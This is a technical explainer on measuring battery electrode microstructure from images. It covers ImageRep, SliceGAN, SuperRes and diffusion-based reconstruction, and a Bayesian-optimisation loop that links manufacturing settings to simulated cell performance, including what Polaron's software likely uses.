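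The researchers tested ImageRep on 50 simulated materials and three real ones. A 95% range should contain the true value 95% of the time. On 11,008 flat images, ImageRep's range did so 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the older method. On 1,400 three-dimensional samples, the rates were 94.6% and 89.7%. For one commercial battery separator, the older method's range contained the true value only 71% of the time.

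Dahari and colleagues then applied ImageRep to a widely cited X-ray scan of a cathode, a cube about 100 micrometres on each side. Its porosity was 36.5%, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. They simulated a cell at each end of that range. The less porous cell had about 11% more capacity at low power and about 9% less at higher power. The 11% looks too large, since they report that low-power capacity was proportional to the share of solid material, which differs by only 5% between the two cells. The reversal still matters because the uncertainty in one scan can change which design looks better.

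Lu and colleagues used a smaller scan to study how ions cross a cathode. ImageRep estimates the share of active material at 40.6%, give or take 4.2 points. They would have needed a volume about 120 times as large to get within 1% of the true value. Their formula linking porosity to tortuosity is therefore based on a small sample.

Whether one image is enough depends on how small a difference an engineer wants to detect. With one image of each coating and 400 independent regions per image, the uncertainty in the difference in porosity is about ±6.6 percentage points, so an engineer can distinguish a coating with 30% porosity from one with 40%, but not from one with 33%.

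ImageRep also requires the material to be similar throughout, which electrodes often are not. If binder has moved to the top of the coating during drying, an image of the top half will be misleading no matter how many regions it contains. An image from the middle of the foil will not show a fault at the edge. ImageRep covers only phase fractions so far, though Dahari and colleagues would like to extend it to surface area and tortuosity.

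It also assumes perfect segmentation, and Dahari and colleagues accept that labelling errors may sometimes be larger than sampling errors. In the earlier example, the back walls of the pores lowered the measured porosity by 3 points, twice the ±1.5 points in the 100-micrometre scan. More images would not fix this, because the software would make the same mistake in each one.

### Which of these methods does Polaron use?

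Polaron's product does much of this work, but the company has not published exactly how. APC lists segmentation and quantitative analysis among the product's functions. In the clearest example, described by the Faraday Institution, Polaron took SEM images of cathodes made from lithium manganese iron phosphate, a cobalt-free material, and segmented them into active particles, carbon and binder, and pores. The Faraday Institution's article also says the platform's 3D reconstructions can provide information on tortuosity, transport and particle size. The Chemical Engineer's *Manchester Prize winner uses AI to improve battery materials* adds that the software can identify particle shapes and possible cracks.

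In Beadle's *AI-Powered Intelligence Could Transform Materials Design*, Squires says that Polaron's vision models, helped by human experts where necessary, saved one customer around 1,000 engineer hours in part of a year, or about six months' work for one person. The company also collects its own data to improve its base models, so its segmentation probably differs from the published tools.

The best evidence linking Polaron to those tools is a conference abstract, *Machine learning for the characterisation and design of battery electrode* (Cooper, 2025). Cooper presents TauFactor 2 and the platinum method among the group's techniques, and says the group set up Polaron "to bring these tools to market". Cooper does not say which tools the product contains, but TauFactor 2 is the most likely, since all three founders wrote it and Polaron reports the quantity it calculates.

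The evidence that Polaron's product uses the other methods is weaker, so for now they are best treated as the founders' research. Squires helped write SAMBA and Kench helped write ImageRep, but neither tool is a confirmed part of the product. Cooper is the only founder who helped write the DINOv2 papers, which do not mention Polaron. The platinum method is a laboratory technique, so someone would have to apply it before sending Polaron the images.

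Imperial College London's *Professor Sam Cooper* lists TauFactor, ImageRep and SAMBA as open-source packages. The licence for TauFactor and SAMBA allows commercial use, so a competitor could build a product on their code. Any lasting advantage in measurement would have to come from Polaron's own models and the experts who check their output. Polaron has not published accuracy figures for either.

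## How can a flat image yield a 3D structure?

A flat micrograph is enough to measure porosity, but calculating the tortuosity factor requires a 3D volume. So does any simulation of ions crossing an electrode, electrons moving through the carbon or liquid soaking into the pores. These all depend on which regions connect, and a flat cut doesn't show most of the connections.

Connected paths form more easily in three dimensions than in two. If someone colours the squares of a large flat grid at random, a connected path across the grid usually appears only once about 59% of the squares are coloured. In a grid of cubes, the threshold is about 31%. Electrodes are not random grids, but their porosity is often 30–40%, so pores that connect well in three dimensions can easily look sealed off in a slice. *MicroLad* (Lee and Ahmed, 2025) reports the same effect in computer-generated structures modelled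 on a fuel-cell anode. Gas diffused through the pores roughly ten times as easily in the full volumes as in flat slices.

Microscopists can image materials in 3D, but each technique has drawbacks. *Fusion of complementary 2D and 3D mesostructural datasets using generative adversarial networks* (Dahari, Kench and colleagues, 2022) puts the resolution of X-ray scans at about 100 nanometres, too coarse for the finest carbon and binder. Carbon and binder also look almost the same as pores in X-ray scans. A scanning electron microscope is about ten times sharper, and a technician can build up a volume by shaving off thin layers with an ion beam and imaging each new face. This destroys the sample and usually covers only a small region. With 50-nanometre voxels, a cube of electrode 100 micrometres on each side would take 2,000 cuts and contain 8 billion voxels. At the same resolution, a flat image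 as wide as the cube and half as high takes one cut and has 2 million pixels.

Steve Kench and Sam Cooper found a way to generate 3D volumes from flat images about two years before they co-founded Polaron. *Generating 3D structures from a 2D slice with GAN-based dimensionality expansion* (Kench and Cooper, 2021) introduced their method, SliceGAN. It generates a new structure whose slices resemble the real micrograph, but does not recover the actual structure behind the cut.

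### Cutting up a generated volume

SliceGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model made up of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator scores images. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to score real images higher than generated ones and adjusting the generator so that its images score higher. If training goes well, the generated images have the same features as the real ones, in the same proportions, without copying any of them.

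A GAN that generates volumes would normally need real volumes for comparison, and an earlier one from Cooper's group did learn from 3D scans. SliceGAN instead cuts up the volumes it generates. The generator produces a cube 64 voxels on each side, and the software takes 64 slices along each of the three axes, which gives 192 flat images. The discriminator scores them alongside patches of the same size from random places in the real micrograph. (A 2020 model for geology, DiAGAN, also scored slices of generated volumes, according to Aouf, Laloy and colleagues (2026) in *Generating Heterogeneous 3D Geological Microstructures from 2D Images*.)

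Each voxel belongs to three slices, one in each direction, so changing it to improve one slice also changes the other two. A stack of realistic but unrelated images would score badly because it would look like noise from the side. A volume can score well in all three directions only if its features continue from one slice to the next.

SliceGAN works best on segmented images, in which every pixel already has a phase label. For each voxel, the generator outputs a probability for each phase, and the software picks the most likely one. Chung and Ye (2021) reran the method in *Feature Disentanglement in generating three-dimensional structure from two-dimensional slice with sliceGAN* and also got considerably better results from segmented images than from greyscale ones. But the generator learns any labelling mistakes along with the structure.

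Training uses the scores to calculate a loss for each network, a number that it tries to make as small as possible. For a generated slice *f* and a real patch *r*, the discriminator's loss is

L_D = D(f) − D(r) + λ(‖∇D(k)‖ − 1)²

and the generator's loss is

L_G = −D(f)

where D(f) and D(r) are the scores. If the generated slice scores −1 and the real patch scores 2, the first two terms of L_D add up to −3. Training the discriminator widens that gap. The generator's loss is 1, and training the generator lowers it by raising the slice's score. Each update combines the losses from all the slices.

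The last term of L_D prevents the discriminator from widening the gap simply by scaling up its scores. Here *k* is a random blend of the two images, and ‖∇D(k)‖ measures how steeply the score changes when the blend changes slightly. The penalty grows as this slope moves away from 1, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A GAN with these losses is called a Wasserstein GAN, after a measure of the distance between two distributions. The losses reduce a problem with the original type of GAN, in which a discriminator that became too accurate too early gave the generator almost no information about how to improve.

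### Why the edges were blurry

While developing SliceGAN, Kench and Cooper noticed that generated volumes were worse near the edges than in the middle. Poor edges hardly matter in a picture of a face, which is usually in the centre, but in a block of material the edges matter as much as the middle, and flaws there can distort a simulation of flow through the whole block.

The cause was the way the generator enlarges its input. It starts with a small block of random numbers and passes it through five layers. Each layer spreads every input value over several outputs and adds up the contributions where they overlap. Three settings control this step:

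- The kernel size, *k*, is the number of outputs that each input covers in one direction.
- The stride, *s*, is how far apart neighbouring inputs start.
- The padding, *p*, is the number of outputs that the layer trims from each end.

With *k* = 4, *s* = 2 and no trimming, three inputs in a row contribute to outputs 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8 respectively. The four outputs in the middle therefore receive two contributions each, while the two at each end receive one. The middle receives four times as many contributions as the corners in a flat image, and eight times as many in a volume. The imbalance grows with each layer. Kench and Cooper found that in a typical generator, about 1,000 times as many parameters contributed to central pixels as to edge pixels.

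They wanted "uniform information density", meaning that every output receives the same number of contributions, and worked out three rules for achieving it:

1. The stride must be smaller than the kernel (*s* < *k*), so that neighbouring inputs overlap and features join up.
2. The kernel size must be divisible by the stride. With *k* = 4 and *s* = 3, only every third output receives an extra contribution, which creates a checkerboard pattern.
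3. The padding must be at least *k* − *s*, which trims off the outputs that received too little.

Few practical combinations satisfy all three rules. Most of SliceGAN's layers use *k* = 4, *s* = 2 and *p* = 2. An input *n* values wide produces an output (*n* − 1)*s* + *k* − 2*p* values wide. The first input is 4 wide, so the first layer's output is (4 − 1) × 2 + 4 − 2 × 2 = 6 wide. The next three layers produce outputs 10, 18 and 34 wide. The last layer trims three values from each end, so its output is 64 wide.

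Because the input starts 4 wide instead of 1, the first layer learns to handle overlapping inputs, so users can later feed in a larger block and get a larger volume. Each extra unit of input width adds 32 voxels to the cube's edge length, so an input 17 wide gives a cube 480 voxels across, or about 111 million voxels in all.

### How well does SliceGAN work?

Training took about four hours on one graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The trained generator produced volumes of 10⁸ voxels in seconds, whereas an older statistical method needed hours for 10⁶. Kench and Cooper call this a 100,000-fold speed-up, a figure that excludes training time. The generator saves little time for someone who needs one small volume, but a lot for someone who needs hundreds, or one big enough to simulate a whole electrode.

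They trained SliceGAN on seven sets of images: a synthetic grain structure, a ceramic, a carbon-fibre composite, a battery separator, steel, an artificial boundary with particles on it, and a battery cathode. Most of the results looked realistic, even in slices at 45 degrees, which the discriminator never checked. Some boundaries in the synthetic grain structure were broken or curved when they should have been continuous and straight. The steel, where colour showed the orientation of each crystal, was less sharp than the others, probably because the networks were too small for a continuous range of colours. The survey *AI Meets Plasticity* (2026) also reports that SliceGAN has trouble with the size and shape of particles, and with very fine grains, when it learns from maps of crystal orientation. An electrode is easier because it has only three phases.

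Kench and Cooper tested SliceGAN numerically only on the cathode. They had a 3D scan of it but trained SliceGAN only on flat sections. They compared 100 samples each from the scan, from SliceGAN and from the earlier GAN that had learned from volumes. For each sample, they measured the share of each phase, the surface area and the relative diffusivity, which is how fast a substance diffuses through a phase compared with open space. The paper shows the results as box plots without listing the values. For both GANs, the medians were very close to those of the real material, but the spread across samples did not match as well, especially for diffusivity.

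The diffusivity result is the most impressive of the three because diffusivity cannot be measured directly from a single slice. But SliceGAN had trained on many sections from different parts of the scan. The test shows that flat images can contain enough information to reproduce a cathode's diffusivity, but it does not show whether one micrograph is enough.

Chung and Ye trained SliceGAN on a single slice and then on several. Both gave stable results, but the structures were simple and synthetic, and Chung and Ye judged them by eye. They also added a control for grain size, which produced convincing intermediate sizes but could not produce sizes outside the range in the training images.

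Other groups have applied SliceGAN to real materials. *A Decade of Generative Adversarial Networks for Porous Material Reconstruction* (2026) describes a study of a two-phase steel in which SliceGAN cut the time for a 3D reconstruction from days to hours. The share of martensite, the harder phase, agreed well with the share in a volume built from real slices. This is a fairly easy test, since one flat image can give the same figure. In a more demanding study of porous ceramics, the pore size and tortuosity factor of the generated volumes agreed well with measurements made by forcing mercury into the pores.

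### What a single image leaves out

One image is enough only if the material looks the same in all directions. In a composite with parallel carbon fibres, a cut across the fibres shows circles and a cut along them shows long rectangles. SliceGAN needs both images and a separate discriminator for each axis. A pressed electrode may also need more than one image, because the rollers squeeze it in only one direction. A cut parallel to the foil would show whether the structure looks different from that side.

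SliceGAN also cannot learn a density that changes gradually across an image. Its five layers each roughly double the size of the volume, so the pattern of calculations repeats every 32 voxels, and the generator cannot make the top of a volume consistently denser than the bottom. This is a weakness for electrodes because fast drying can leave extra binder at the top of the coating. Trained on an image of such an electrode, SliceGAN would scatter the binder-rich patches throughout the volume. A simulation of that volume would miss the layer of blocked pores near the surface, which an engineer adjusting the drying ovens needs to see.

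Generating a larger volume does not correct for an unrepresentative image. If a micrograph shows 34% porosity in a material that has 30%, a generator that learns the image perfectly will produce volumes of any size with about 34% porosity.

Even a representative image does not fully determine the 3D structure. Sui, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from high-resolution 2D images to reconstruct 3D microstructures* that different 3D arrangements can have the same 2D statistics. Kench and Cooper's artificial boundary is an example. They checked slices only in the two directions perpendicular to the boundary, leaving out the view from above. The generator arranged the particles in long diagonal ridges, which looked like ordinary particles in both directions. Checking a third direction would probably catch these ridges, but a structure can look right along all three axes and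 still be wrong in directions between them.

Connections between pores are particularly easy to get wrong. A random cut rarely passes through the narrowest part of the neck between two pores, so the training images contain little information about it, yet this part limits how much can pass through. Under the same pressure, the flow of liquid through a round channel is proportional to the fourth power of its width. If a generator makes the necks 10% too narrow, the share of each slice taken up by pores hardly changes, but the flow through the necks falls by about a third. Diffusion falls by only about a fifth, because it depends only on the necks' cross-sectional area.

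### Adding a coarse 3D scan

Dahari and colleagues' method, SuperRes, supplies some of this missing information by combining a sharp 2D image with a coarse 3D scan of the same material. The scan shows how the large particles are arranged, and the 2D image provides the fine detail.

In SuperRes, the generator receives the scan as well as random numbers. The discriminator still compares slices of the result with the sharp image. The software also blurs the generated volume to the scan's resolution and calculates the average squared difference between the two, *E*. If *E* is above 0.005, it adds a second term to the generator's loss:

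L_G = −D(f) + 10E

Smaller differences carry no penalty, so the generator can smooth the blocky corners that the coarse voxels create.

Dahari and colleagues tested SuperRes on a cathode, a battery separator and a fuel-cell anode. Each time, they made a coarse version of a detailed volume and tried to restore the detail. The anode's reaction takes place where all three phases meet, so they measured how common these boundaries were. The generated samples averaged 0.01028, about 5% below the originals' average of 0.01087. For the separator, six images totalling less than a million pixels were enough, but fewer images did not work.

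SliceGAN generated the "original" volume in the cathode test, so the test shows only that SuperRes can reproduce another model's output. In SuperRes's reconstruction, the surface area between pores and binder was also closer to the value in the flat image than to that in the volume, so an unrepresentative image can still lead to an inaccurate reconstruction.

For a fourth demonstration, they combined a real X-ray scan of a cathode (400-nanometre voxels) with a real SEM image (50-nanometre pixels). Each voxel of the scan became 512 smaller ones, producing a cube 96 micrometres wide with about 7 billion voxels. Nobody had a real volume at that resolution to compare it with.

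The generated volume may overstate the amount of carbon and binder, which took up 50.6% of it, compared with 11.1% in an earlier reconstruction that had added them statistically. If active particles kept the 40% share they had in the scan, only about 9% of the generated volume was pore, far below the usual 30–40%. Dahari and colleagues acknowledge that the SEM image was unrepresentative, since active particles filled 58% of it. They also note that the back walls of pores may have made the binder look more plentiful than it was. So combining two sources helps only if both describe the material accurately. When several volumes would fit the scan, SuperRes can at least show the range by generating volumes from different random numbers.

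### Newer methods

Many recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, they start with pure noise and clean it up in steps. *Seeing the middle* (Niu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the inside of electrodes from low-resolution images of their surfaces.

Lee and Ahmed's MicroLad trains a diffusion model on small patches from a single flat image. To make a volume, it removes noise from slices along each of the three axes in turn, so that the slices gradually become consistent with one another. It does most of this on a compressed version of the data. Generating a volume of 64 voxels on each side takes less than 10 seconds, compared with more than 30 minutes for an earlier diffusion method that worked directly on the pixels.

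MicroLad can also adjust a finished volume towards a target, such as the original image's two-point correlation, the same pixel-pair measure that ImageRep uses. The table gives the error in that measure for a fuel-cell anode.

| Phase | SliceGAN | MicroLad without steering | MicroLad with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pore | 11.0% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Ceramic | 8.5% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Nickel | 2.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% |

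Without steering, MicroLad is about as accurate as SliceGAN. Steering reduces the errors sharply, but it directly minimises the difference that the table measures, so the improvement is weaker evidence of accuracy on other properties. Lee and Ahmed calculated the errors by comparing slices with the original flat image, so the table also does not show whether the pores connect correctly in 3D. The ability to steer may be more useful than the gain in accuracy, because an engineer can ask for a structure with more surface area or easier diffusion.

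Aouf and colleagues ran a tougher test, comparing SliceGAN with their own method, DimExDAM, which combines a diffusion model with a GAN. DimExDAM builds a volume in eight steps, and one discriminator checks slices in all three directions. They trained both methods on three flat slices from each of five scanned samples: sandstone, a carbonate rock, Boom Clay, and two samples of illite, another clay. They withheld the rest of each scan, generated 150 volumes per sample with each method, and simulated how easily fluid would flow through them.

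On the sandstone, the carbonate and Boom Clay, SliceGAN's volumes had too little pore space and far too little flow, in several cases by more than a factor of ten, while DimExDAM's volumes fell within the range of the real samples. On the two illites, both methods overlapped with the real samples and with each other. Aouf and colleagues blame these errors on SliceGAN's three separate discriminators, which may pull the generator in conflicting directions. They had expected trouble with complicated materials like Boom Clay, but sandstone was one of their simpler cases, so complexity cannot fully explain the errors.

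This is the best evidence so far that SliceGAN's volumes can look reasonable and still have the wrong connections. It does not directly contradict the good result on the cathode, because Aouf and colleagues trained on far fewer images, and fluid flow is more sensitive to narrow necks than the diffusion that Kench and Cooper measured, though SliceGAN's diffusivity was often wrong too. Each team also tested its own method, and developers usually know how to get the best out of their own software. DimExDAM's volumes vary too little in porosity, so an engineer who relied on them would underestimate how much a material varies from place to place.

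Sui and colleagues take a different approach, closer to SuperRes. They studied a composite with carbon fibres 7 micrometres thick. In an ordinary laboratory X-ray scan, each fibre is less than three voxels wide, so neighbouring fibres blur together. They trained one network to outline fibres in sharp SEM images, then trained a second to find the same outlines in X-ray images of the same places, partly by copying the first network's pattern of which spots look alike. Once trained, the second network needs only the X-ray scan. Its output describes the actual specimen, whereas SliceGAN, MicroLad and DimExDAM generate a new one.

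They checked it against a much sharper scan from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Fibres filled 71.85% of the reconstruction and 71.89% of the reference. The reconstruction correctly traced 90% of the total length of the fibres, compared with 75% when they simply enlarged the coarse scan. However, the input was a blurred copy of the synchrotron scan, and this copy is probably cleaner than a real laboratory scan. The method sharpens the image only across the fibres, and nearly parallel fibres are much easier to follow than winding pores.

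At the end of 2026, SliceGAN is still a common benchmark for newer methods, but it is no longer the obvious choice for every material. Neither Lee and Ahmed nor Aouf and colleagues tested it on a battery cathode, the material for which Kench and Cooper reported their best evidence. A battery maker could test it on a particular electrode by paying for one high-quality 3D scan, training SliceGAN on a few flat slices from it, and comparing the tortuosity factor of the generated volumes with the scan's.

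## How does the software get from a structure to a manufacturing recipe?

An engineer can use a 3D volume to calculate how easily ions would cross an electrode, but the calculation doesn't show how to make a better one. Using a battery model to find the ideal structure doesn't help much either. Finegan and colleagues point out that optimising with the standard models leads to smaller particles, more surface area and a lower tortuosity factor. A factory probably couldn't make the resulting electrode, and if it could, someone would still have to work out the settings. Finegan and colleagues suggest searching through manufacturing settings instead, so that every candidate structure comes with a recipe.

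Cooper gave an early outline of a system that does this in *Machine learning for the characterization and design of battery electrodes* (2023), and Cooper's later abstracts repeat it with small changes. Kench, Squires and colleagues published the main paper, *Li-ion battery design through microstructural optimization using generative AI*, in *Matter* in 2024. The description here is based on Cooper's abstracts and the article by Finegan and colleagues, which explain the steps but give no figures for how well those steps work together.

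The system is a loop with four steps:

1. A generative model takes a set of processing parameters and produces a 3D microstructure.
2. TauFactor 2 takes the microstructure and calculates properties such as porosity, surface area and tortuosity factor.
3. PyBaMM, a battery simulator, takes those properties and predicts how the cell will perform. The engineer picks one result, such as the energy delivered, as the score.
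4. Bayesian optimisation takes the score, considers it alongside all the earlier ones and chooses the next set of processing parameters.

Cooper and colleagues call this approach modular. An alloy designer could, in principle, replace the battery simulator with a model of the alloy's strength and keep the rest.

### From settings to structure

SliceGAN's generator turns random numbers into a volume. A conditional generator also receives the processing parameters. During training, the discriminator receives each image together with its parameters, so a realistic image of a lightly pressed electrode scores badly if it is paired with a high pressure. The generator therefore has to learn how the structure changes with the parameters. Once trained, it can produce many samples of the same electrode from different random numbers, or show how the structure changes when only the pressure changes.

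The method is not specific to batteries. For example, the 2023 article *Parameters, Properties, and Process* used conditional GANs to generate SEM images for a new extrusion process.

The training data are images of electrodes made at known settings. This step needs no battery tests, and a method like SliceGAN can work from 2D images. But someone has to make each electrode under carefully controlled settings, which Finegan and colleagues describe as far from trivial.

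In *Small Features; Big Impact*, Cooper (2025) lists porosity, the share of active material and "binder behaviour" as examples of processing parameters. An operator can weigh out the active material but controls the other two only indirectly. If the loop recommends 32% porosity, the factory still has to find the roller pressure that produces it. Finding that pressure is routine, but getting the binder to behave as specified may not be. With these inputs, the loop produces something between a specification and a complete recipe. Finegan and colleagues also suggest using roller pressure as an input, which would bring the output closer to actual machine settings.

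### From structure to performance

PyBaMM is free software with thousands of users in universities and industry, according to *PyBaMM*, a page from OxRSE, the Oxford group that led its original development. Its standard model dates from the early 1990s and is named after its inventors, Doyle, Fuller and Newman. NumFOCUS's *PyBaMM* says the software can solve this model in under 0.1 seconds.

The model is fast because it leaves out most of the structure. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model*, a 2025 paper, explains that the model treats each electrode as a uniform porous material and follows the ions along a single line through the cell. It represents the active particles as perfect spheres along that line and tracks how lithium spreads from each sphere's surface to its centre.

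A volume 64 voxels on each side contains 262,144 labels, but the model receives only a few averages. Two electrodes with the same averages get the same score, even if one has cracked particles. A 3D simulation would keep more of the detail. Cooper's 2023 abstract mentions one called VoxCel, which works directly on voxels, but the later abstracts do not. *BattMo* (2025), a paper by the developers of a rival program, reports that PyBaMM gained 2D and 3D simulation only in 2025.

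Averages are especially misleading when the structure changes with depth. Suppose the tortuosity factor is 4 in the half of an electrode nearest the separator and 2 in the half nearest the foil, with the same porosity throughout. The average is 3, and swapping the halves wouldn't change it. But every ion passes through the region next to the separator, while only some continue to the foil. If particles at all depths take up lithium at the same rate, the voltage loss in the electrolyte is 40% higher with the more tortuous half next to the separator than with it next to the foil. Cooper therefore proposes measuring the tortuosity factor at each depth and using the whole profile in the battery model.

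Anyone can assemble the second half of the loop from free software. *PyBOP* (Planden, Courtier and colleagues, 2024) describes a package that searches for better cell designs using PyBaMM's models, and TauFactor is also free. The trained generator is harder to copy because it depends on images of a particular manufacturer's electrodes.

### Choosing the next trial

If an engineer can set the binder share, coating weight, oven temperature and roller pressure to ten levels each, there are 10,000 combinations. Bayesian optimisation tries a few of them, predicts how the rest would score and uses the predictions to decide what to try next. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes its two main parts: a statistical model of the scores, called a surrogate, and a rule for choosing the next trial.

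The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes have similar scores. It gives each untested recipe a predicted score and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose the score is the energy, in watt-hours, that a litre of electrode delivers in a fast discharge. Before any trials, the surrogate predicts a score of 450 for every recipe, with a standard deviation of 40. The first recipe tested scores 500.

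For a very similar recipe, with a correlation of 0.9, the prediction rises to 495 and the standard deviation falls to 17. At a correlation of 0.5, the prediction is 475 and the standard deviation is 35. For a recipe so different that its correlation is zero, they stay at 450 and 40.

After 20 trials, suppose the best score is still 500 and the engineer is considering three recipes:

| Recipe | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 500 | Expected improvement |
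|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a slight change to the best recipe | 505 | 5 | 84% | 5.4 |
| B: thinner coating, higher pressure | 495 | 25 | 42% | 7.7 |
| C: much hotter oven | 470 | 20 | 7% | 0.6 |

The last column is the most common rule for choosing a trial. It gives the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best score so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero. For a predicted score μ, a standard deviation σ and a best score b, the formula is

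EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z.

The software picks B, although B's predicted score is below the current best. A would probably beat the current best, but only slightly, while B could beat it by a lot. If B then scores 515, A is hardly worth trying, because its expected improvement over the new best is only 0.04. If B scores 480, the surrogate lowers its predictions for similar recipes, and the software probably picks A next. The process repeats until the budget runs out.

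Because each trial can change all four settings at once, the search can find combinations that an engineer adjusting one setting at a time would miss. But Frazier recommends the method for problems with fewer than 20 variables and up to a few hundred trials. An electrode line has hundreds of parameters, so someone still has to decide which ones to include.

How much time Bayesian optimisation saves depends on how long each trial takes. If generating, measuring and simulating one design took 20 seconds, a computer could try all 10,000 combinations in 56 hours, and the engineer would not need the method. With eight settings, trying every combination at the same speed would take 63 years.

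The savings are greater when each trial requires building a real battery. Finegan and colleagues suggest using the same method to choose the next cell to build. *AI-Guided Design and Optimization of Graphite-Based Anodes via Iterative Experimental Feedback* (2026) describes a loop of this kind, in which software from the company Citrine chose recipes and roller pressures over several rounds of experiments. Each anode spent 12 hours in an oven and another 12 in a vacuum before the researchers could assemble a cell.

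### How the loop can mislead

An optimiser looks for exceptional scores, some of which are errors. Suppose 100 recipes would perform equally well in a real battery, but each simulated score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3%. On average, the best-looking recipe will appear about 7.5% better than it really is. Generating several volumes for each recipe reduces this problem. It also helps to choose the recipe with the best prediction from the surrogate instead of the best single result, an option that Frazier describes.

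Neither remedy helps if the generator makes the same mistake every time. The surrogate's standard deviation describes uncertainty about the next simulated score, not about a real electrode. If the generator always draws the wrong structure at high pressure, more trials will shrink that standard deviation around the wrong score.

Such mistakes are most likely for recipes far from the training data. A manufacturer with images from 50 recipes has covered 0.5% of the 10,000 combinations. For the rest, a conditional GAN relies on patterns it has found between settings and images, with no physics to constrain it. Finegan and colleagues warn that users must validate the results. For example, if the training electrodes were all pressed gently enough to keep their particles whole, the generator may produce an image of a much denser electrode with intact particles packed closely together, when real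 rollers would have crushed them. The battery model cannot detect this error because it represents all particles as perfect spheres.

Errors also build up from one step to the next. In the earlier example, the back walls of pores lowered the measured porosity from 30% to 27%. If the generator also makes the necks between pores too narrow and raises the tortuosity factor by 10%, the calculated effective diffusion rate is 18% too low.

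Some errors matter less when the engineer only wants to rank recipes, since the same software evaluates them all. But an error of the same size can affect some recipes more than others. Slow diffusion limits dense electrodes more than porous ones, so a loop that underestimates diffusion will tend to recommend more pores than the battery needs.

### What the checks can catch

Cooper acknowledges that generative models can produce physically implausible features, but says that depth profiles of tortuosity, constraints on phase topology, and tests of representativeness reduce the risk.

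A depth profile can reveal a blocked layer that an average would hide, but it is most useful when there is a real electrode to compare it with. For a recipe that nobody has made, an engineer can check whether the profile looks reasonable, but not whether it is accurate.

Topology concerns how things connect. Cooper's abstract does not list the constraints, but one might require the pores to form a continuous path across the electrode, and another might forbid particles that float in empty space. Rules like these exclude impossible structures, but not possible ones that belong to a different recipe. For example, they would allow a structure with evenly spread binder even if fast drying would have moved the binder to the surface.

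Representativeness tests such as ImageRep can detect when a good score is due to chance in a small sample, but not when a generator consistently gets the porosity wrong.

Cooper says the structures generated with these safeguards are consistent with trends in X-ray scans. That is encouraging, but a model can reproduce a trend and still get the values wrong. X-ray scans also show carbon and binder poorly.

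Finegan and colleagues recommend testing a generator on materials for which real data exist, by comparing properties that it did not learn to match directly. A manufacturer could make this test harder by leaving one recipe out of the training data, generating a structure for that recipe, and comparing it with the real electrode.

The comparison can also use electrical measurements. *Comprehensive parameter and electrochemical dataset for a 1 Ah graphite/LNMO battery cell*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to measure tortuosity. The researchers fill an electrode with an electrolyte whose ions cannot enter the active particles, apply a small alternating voltage at frequencies from 10 millihertz to 50 kilohertz, and calculate the tortuosity from the response. This would expose errors from segmentation and the generator together, but would not show which of the two caused them. Cooper reports that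 measuring tortuosity by depth helps reconcile these electrical measurements with values from X-ray scans.

### Three other loops

Other groups have published similar loops in more detail. In *Deep Kernel Bayesian Optimisation for Closed-Loop Electrode Microstructure Design with User-Defined Properties* (2025), Gayon-Lombardo, Pino-Muñoz and colleagues searched for better cathode structures. Choi and colleagues searched for a way to make better cathode particles. In *Toward High-Performance Energy and Power Battery Cells with Machine Learning-Based Optimization* (2023), Duquesnoy, Liu and colleagues used physics simulations from ARTISTIC, a European research project on battery manufacturing.

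| | Gayon-Lombardo and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Duquesnoy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | 64 inputs to a GAN | Chemical conditions, such as pH | Active material, slurry solids, compression |
| Starting data | 13,824 overlapping pieces of a 3D scan | Images from 55 sets of conditions | 174 simulated electrodes |
| Search method | Bayesian: 50 starting points, usually up to 500 more trials | Particle swarm: 40 points, under 50 rounds | Bayesian: 300 trials |
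| What it scores | Surface area, ease of diffusion | Match to a target particle shape | Simulated energy and power |
| Physical test of the result | None | Made the material and tested cells | None |

Gayon-Lombardo and colleagues, also at Imperial, trained their GAN on a scan of a single cathode. Their search changes the 64 numbers that the generator normally receives at random, and TauFactor measures each resulting volume. When they maximised the surface area of the active particles, the resulting volumes had more active material and less pore space. They then maximised diffusion through the pores while holding porosity steady. Diffusion still improved, though less than without the constraint, and they attribute the gain to less tortuous pores. This supports the idea that an electrode can be improved without changing its ingredients.

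But the 64 numbers have no direct physical meaning, so the search produces a picture of a better electrode without instructions for making it. Conditioning on processing parameters is meant to solve this problem. The search can also use inputs that were rare in training. Each number in a training input came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one in 370 fell above 3 or below −3, while the search could use anything from −5 to 5. Gayon-Lombardo and colleagues report that the results still looked realistic, but leave simulations of a full cell to future work.

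ARTISTIC starts from physical settings and calculates what happens to the particles in the slurry, the oven and the rollers. This gives it a better basis than a GAN for predicting untested recipes, as long as the simulation includes the relevant physics. But simulating one slurry and its dried electrode takes about 150 hours on a computing cluster. If all 174 cases needed their own slurry and ran one after another, they would take about three years.

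Duquesnoy and colleagues passed six properties of each simulated electrode, including thickness, porosity and tortuosity factor, to a Doyle-Fuller-Newman battery model. They then trained a Gaussian process to predict energy and power in seconds, directly from the three settings. They withheld a fifth of the cases from training, and on those cases the predictions accounted for about 98% of the variation in both energy and power. The Gaussian process is therefore a good substitute for the simulations, but this result does not test the simulations against real batteries. They say that earlier experiments validated the ARTISTIC models. Their battery model simplifies the structure, for example by treating the carbon and binder as a complete barrier to ions.

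The search's best recipe for energy per unit of mass in a one-hour discharge was 96.8% active material, a slurry with 50.8% solids, and 12.8% compression. For very slow discharge, the best recipe had 72.6% solids and 35.3% compression. The share of active material was 96.8% in every case because that was the highest value allowed, and 72.6% solids is just below the limit of 72.8%. Better recipes may therefore lie outside the allowed ranges. An engineer would have to extend the simulations to find out, and check that the electrode still holds together with so little binder.

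*Particle scale design of lithium ion battery cathodes* also combines physics with machine learning, but focuses on pressing. The study simulates how the particles move under the rollers and uses the results to train simpler models.

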